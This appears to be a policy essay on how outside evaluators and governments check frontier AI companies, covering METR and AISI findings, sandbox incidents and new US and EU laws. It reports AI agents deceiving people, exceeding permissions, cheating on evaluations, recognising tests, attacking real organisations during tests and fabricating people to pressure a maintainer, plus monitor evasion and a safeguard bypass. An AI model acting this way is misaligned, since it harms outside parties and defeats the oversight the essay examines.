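METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR examined what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that to become considerably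 more plausible within months.

METR also found things that the companies had not published. Its evidence for the *Progress Report* (2026) included incidents that companies had reported to it privately. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

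The companies' monitoring varied in quality. The METR employee who spent three weeks inside Anthropic posed as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been able to read the employee's notes and brainstorming. The companies' most capable models have to write out any long chain of reasoning, and monitors can read it, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to disable the monitors. METR could reach this conclusion partly because the companies had shared details of how they built the models, which it could not have learned by questioning a chatbot.

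METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public facts METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the public report or its conclusions, although all four saw a draft a week before it came out. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admitted that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

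Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so a fifth company could have taken part, disliked METR's findings, and left without readers knowing.

METR was unusually frank about its dependence on developers' goodwill. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers and regulators would probably have found them useful. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but a developer can still decline to invite it back.

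METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. No second report on the four companies seems to have appeared by early December.

### What Anthropic knew and what METR could establish

Anthropic is the best case for comparing what insiders know with what outsiders can establish, because METR has reviewed its public risk reports with access to non-public material. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

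Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers of the public report would have struggled to reach that view themselves. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but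 it could have led readers to think the company's estimate was comfortably below two.

Better access did not remove the uncertainty, partly because Anthropic was uncertain too. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have been surprising. METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

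The redaction terms were somewhat better than in the spring. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. The public therefore knew that most of the best evidence was missing.

An outsider with this kind of access can judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. Establishing that the company has handed over all the relevant evidence is much harder, and finding a rare problem in that evidence is harder still. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had attacked real organisations. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Auditors therefore need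 software that can search a company's logs, and permission to use it.

### What have government testers found?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several of OpenAI's models under arrangements that OpenAI describes as voluntary. In spring 2026, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 also did slightly better than Mythos Preview on separate expert-level security tasks.

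Testers also looked for a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to DigitalToday, they found one in about six hours, and it worked on every malicious prompt they had prepared. OpenAI then patched the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented a final check of the patch, so nobody outside the company had confirmed that it worked.

AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the model's release. It found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The published result could warn users and influence later models, but it came too late to affect the decision to release Astra.

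By July 2026 the institute's staff were attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses, in addition to testing the models themselves. These attacks provide some evidence of how well a company could control a model it never releases, which tests of public products cannot provide.

### Why can a careful test still mislead?

Testers often have too little time and computing power. AISI found that agents solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power, so a low score may partly reflect the tester's limited computing power. Longer tasks make this worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Measuring that directly requires writing such tasks and finding skilled people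 willing to spend days on them.

Anyone can test a model once it is public. METR says it evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement. But when access is voluntary, a developer can refuse to show outsiders its unreleased models or its records, and even skilled auditors can't make up for that. xAI, which released a model that failed its own honesty test, was not among the four companies named in METR's trial.

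Too few people are also qualified to do this work, and much of it falls to one organisation, METR. In 2026 METR assessed the four companies, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tested new models before release, and joined the embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and AISI also wanted it to review accidents in their own tests. If METR's methods missed a type of problem, most of the industry's outside checks could miss it too.

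Models that recognise a test are a more fundamental problem, because they may behave better during it than they usually do. In April 2026 AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and trying to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. OpenAI cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider its findings on whether the model knew it was being evaluated.

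Models also cheat on evaluations. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The Decoder describes one case in which testers accidentally set an impossible task, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI said that no cheating had yet escaped the manual review behind its published results. This is only partly reassuring, because AISI could not have counted cheating it missed, and it warned that manual review might not keep up.

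Testers don't agree on how to measure danger either. Government institutes use different methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between British and American tests, according to Raconteur. The objection is reasonable, because the same model could pass in one country and fail in another. But developers could more easily train a model to pass a single fixed test, and that test would soon be out of date. It might be better to standardise what testers must disclose, such as the time, access and computing power they had, and let them keep changing the tests.

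### When the test causes the accident

Outside testing can be dangerous, because testers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into three organisations while in a test environment run by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

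In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 found the site, broke in, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it worked out that the system was real and continued.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. So a model's confusion about whether it is in a test can make it look safer during an evaluation than it is, and can also lead it to attack real people.

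OpenAI and Meta also had accidents in Irregular's tests. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given its model internet access, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with its partner, and acknowledged that both sides could have checked the connections and watched the tests in real time. In September, after scanning 481 million transcripts, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from the same contractor's tests. It now sets conditions that outside partners must meet before testing unreleased models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

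Irregular blamed the accidents on "human oversight", meaning a mistake by its staff, who normally check that a fictional target doesn't share a real company's name. It thought better use of existing safeguards would have prevented most such incidents. It also argued that testers sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers have it and a test without it may underestimate the danger (CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular still cut off internet access entirely until it could develop a new way to contain the models.

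The models reached the internet because the tests were misconfigured, but that does not explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later alignment assessment contradicted that explanation, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

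AISI had an accident of its own that month, after deliberately giving its test agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, ten of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

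AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began, then contained the incident within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. OpenAI had made much the same mistakes before the Hugging Face break-in, so AISI's status as an independent government body did not protect it from them.

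The accidents do not seem to have turned developers against outside testing. Anthropic says that partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone. In August OpenAI (2026) said that independent testing helps it validate and understand risks, and promised to review how it agrees on the scope of tests, internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. Both companies presented outside testing as a source of evidence for their own decisions, and neither proposed giving testers a say in whether to release a model.

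### The security cost of letting people in

Every organisation with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another place to attack. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 someone stole a key it used to run public models. Over three weeks the thief used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing power that strange patterns looked normal.

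In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff, possibly to get access to frontier models. At about the same time, a bug left some sensitive model outputs exposed. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered the bug, and it has since hired a head of security.

Contractors can be a weak point too. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had used the restricted Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

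The risk of a leak grows with each outside organisation a developer lets in. If each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, a developer that let in ten would face about an 18% chance of at least one serious leak. This is a reason to give a few auditors deep access instead of giving many a little, though doing so would make the industry even more dependent on organisations like METR.

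Brundage and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by having auditors work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, or by dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. Another option is a secure computing environment where an auditor can test a model but not copy it, and the developer cannot see the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until it works for frontier models, an auditor who uses the developer's computers has to trust the developer not to watch the tests and prepare the next model for them.

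## What can governments now inspect, and how have they used that power?

Outside evaluators have so far entered AI companies by invitation, and governments have few powers to enter without one. American state laws mostly require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The European Union's AI Act lets officials test a model, but by early December 2026 the European Commission was publicly known only to have asked questions. The US federal government has no law for inspecting AI models, but in June it made Anthropic withdraw two of them.

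### Who writes the rules, and who checks them?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and place their heaviest duties on developers earning more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework and publish a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

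Under all three laws, the developer chooses its own danger thresholds. Officials receive its reports, and the state can take it to court for breaking the law, but no official has to test a model or approve its release. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but California's legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents.

Under Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, although the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes away. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, including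 whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could ask what happens when executives reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own rules, not whether those rules are any good, which is also the main weakness of the chemical industry's certification. The company only has to send the state a redacted copy of the audit report, so an auditor it chose and paid will see more than the officials who enforce the law.

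The EU's AI Act also relies on developers' own work. Companies that sell the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following an official code of practice.

European officials have much more power if they doubt what a company tells them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. It can then require the company to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and it can impose fines.

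| Law | Who writes the safety rules | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | The state reads the developer's reports | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The state reads the developer's reports | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | An auditor hired by the developer, once a year | Audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The developer, within duties set by the Act | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Powers since August 2026 |

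### Why let companies write the rules?

Lawmakers who know little about a fast-changing technology can easily write bad rules, but if they wait until they know more, harm may come first. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, and present SB 53 as a way out. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them. Officials then verify the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

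The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for the state's approach. Some free-market thinkers also accept part of the argument. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

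This is a good argument for letting a company write the first draft of its rules, but not an argument against checking, and SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that officials hear enough about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since taken jobs with companies it discusses. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write it, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI.

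The Hugging Face break-in shows how an incident could go unreported. Under the Illinois law, which largely follows California's, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in physically hurt nobody. A developer would also have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The developer would make that judgment first, and if it decided the risk had not increased enough, officials might never learn of the incident.

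OpenAI's September 2026 policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), proposes a clearer duty, under which developers would promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into during development or testing. This duty would cover the Hugging Face case without requiring anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

### What became of the bills for independent checks?

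According to the recorded history of California's SB 813, the bill on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the state Senate accepted the final amendments by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, and the governor signed the bill on 9 September. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) also lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's laws. GovBuddy's summary conflicts with this record, giving 26 August as the date of the last action. It also says the law creates a state commission to oversee AI, but that commission comes from an earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis.

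The signed text gives the job of setting criteria for IVOs to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, rather than to a commission. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, praises the law as the first of its kind but calls its framework voluntary. The law could help create a supply of qualified auditors, but it doesn't give California the power to send one into a company.

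A provision in Massachusetts would go further by requiring leading developers to have independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 120 days, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The evaluators would judge the danger for themselves, regardless of the company's framework, and the public would see their findings. A separate yearly audit would check compliance, as in Illinois.

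The Massachusetts evaluators would visit about as often as developers release major models, while a company could release three between one Illinois audit and the next. But Massachusetts could not use the evaluators' findings to halt development.

Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks, and one of its executives compared them to taking a car's engine apart every few months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with other big technology companies. OpenAI's worry is reasonable if companies would have to hold back a model until the evaluators had finished. The delay would be smaller if the reviews were held on a fixed schedule, since the state couldn't stop a release anyway.

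The provision may never become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the state Senate put it into an economic development bill in July, while the House passed its own version without any AI rules. Six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. They were still negotiating on 3 December, and the bill will fail unless both chambers approve a final version by 5 January 2027.

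### Nineteen days without two models

The US government acted faster and with less legal authority. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, whatever the order says. Participation is not very voluntary if a company that declines to cooperate might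 lose its best product for nearly three weeks.

The government's methods are also hard to examine. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing detailed tests for hacking or weapons could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them. But the government could safely publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, what counts as too dangerous and how a company can appeal. Without this information, developers can't tell what they have to do to stay on the market, and the public can't judge whether the government is too strict or too lenient.

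### Europe's questions about the escaped agents

The European Commission has taken its formal steps much more slowly. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had first reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

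This is already more than an invited evaluator can do. If METR finds a company's answers inadequate, it can say so publicly or stop working with the company. The Commission can demand better answers and test the model if it still isn't satisfied.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of how far those powers reach. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers doubt the AI Act applies. They point to an exemption for research, and the break-ins happened while companies were testing models, including OpenAI's research prototype. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could inspect the products that customers use but not the experiments that caused the break-ins, much as outside evaluators used to test only finished models.

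The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month, although the decision could be delayed until January (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### The case against inspection

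Critics of inspection can find support in both episodes. One danger is that politicians will misuse the power. A government that can take a company's best model off the market can also punish a company it dislikes or spare one it favours. The June withdrawal does not prove this happened, and officials pressured OpenAI too. But without a public standard, nobody outside the government can rule out misuse.

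The same episode is also a reason to pass an inspection law. The Commerce Department used power it already had to make Anthropic withdraw its models, without needing such a law. A statute could require officials to give written reasons, set a deadline and let a court review the decision. Without a statute, officials would keep this power and could continue to improvise how they use it.

Inspection could also help the largest companies by burdening their smaller rivals. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting developers below $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of its revenue, hardly enough to keep it out of the market. Large companies could gain more by influencing the tests. They employ most of the experts, so officials will need their advice, and a company can recommend tests that its own models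 pass.

Officials may be too slow or too poorly informed to inspect AI companies effectively. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. More than 20 weeks later, the Commission was still reading replies, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Commission's powers began only in August, and a careful procedure protects companies from rash decisions, but an inspection that lasts through two model releases can't prevent much.

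Governments can hire technical skill, up to a point. Britain's AI Security Institute has found ways around safeguards that a developer's own staff had missed, although it also let its test agents attack real people. Acting quickly is harder, because officials have to respect legal rights that a company's safety team can ignore. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for stronger rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If officials are slow, they need legal power and access before an emergency, since they won't have time to get them during one.

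Inspectors can leak secrets or have them stolen. METR lost control of a key to public models in March, and a government office that held the weights of unreleased models would be a far more attractive target. Officials usually don't need to hold the weights, because they can work on the developer's premises. Illinois lets companies require this of auditors. But an inspector who can't take anything away will find it harder to repeat the work later or show it to a second expert.

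Rivals abroad may carry on without inspection. This is a serious objection to long delays, because a country that holds back its own companies for a year could lose its lead and still face the danger. It is a much weaker objection to inspection, because officials can read logs, interview staff and test a model while the company keeps working on it. The EU's rules also apply to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it built the model. They would not cover a foreign military project or a company that never sold there, and only an agreement between governments could deal with those.

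### What are the companies asking for?

Developers themselves have started asking for governments to have some of these powers. Anthropic has expanded its proposals over the year. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order to go further and make testing mandatory for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

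At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
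- The government could block training that it found too risky.

He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

A confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, suggests that Anthropic would set a high bar for blocking a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), officials could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The state laws define catastrophic risk in much the same way. But officials would have to show that a model could do that much harm before it had done any, and the developer would hold the best evidence.

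OpenAI also asks for mandatory national rules in its September statement. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, writes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and that independent verification should replace this. The rules would apply only to the few companies building the most capable models. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. OpenAI calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but it is much vaguer about who could order a company to stop than Amodei is in his essay.

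It also supports independent audits in Massachusetts, three weeks after OpenAI criticised that state's bill. The two positions are compatible because the bill contains both a yearly compliance audit and more demanding evaluations every 120 days, and OpenAI had objected to the evaluations. A company can therefore truthfully say it supports independent checks while opposing the one most likely to contradict its claims.

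### Why would a company ask for constraints?

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to write the rules to its own advantage. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Opponents of regulation are not the only ones who are suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. He does not think the industry should be allowed to police itself.

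A common speed limit could suit the leader. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and every developer has to wait 90 days after building a much stronger model. Anthropic stays three months ahead, with less risk that someone overtakes it by cutting corners. But it gives up the chance to use its best model immediately and extend its lead to a year, and a company that cared only about winning might prefer to take that chance.

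Self-interest is also a weaker explanation for Anthropic's support of the Massachusetts bill, because the evaluations would be public, frequent and outside the company's control, and would apply to Anthropic as much as to its competitors. OpenAI's backing for SB 813 is weaker evidence of a willingness to accept constraints, because the law doesn't require developers to do anything and the company announced its support on 9 September, the day the governor signed the bill. OpenAI does admit that it had declined to endorse some of these bills earlier and changed its mind as its models became more capable.

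The requests are informative even if they are self-interested. They fit the economic models of a race, in which a company that would fall behind by being careful alone wants a rule that also binds its rivals. They also suggest that the people who know these companies' internal safeguards best don't expect those safeguards to be enough under competition. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei, who heads a big technology company himself, warned that such companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

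It is weaker evidence about which rules to adopt, because a developer can know that it needs outside oversight and still want that oversight to be lenient. Congress may soon have to decide. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation, although Trump has dismissed such calls. Once a bill specifies who can enter a company, what they can see and whether they can stop a training run, developers will have to support or oppose each power.
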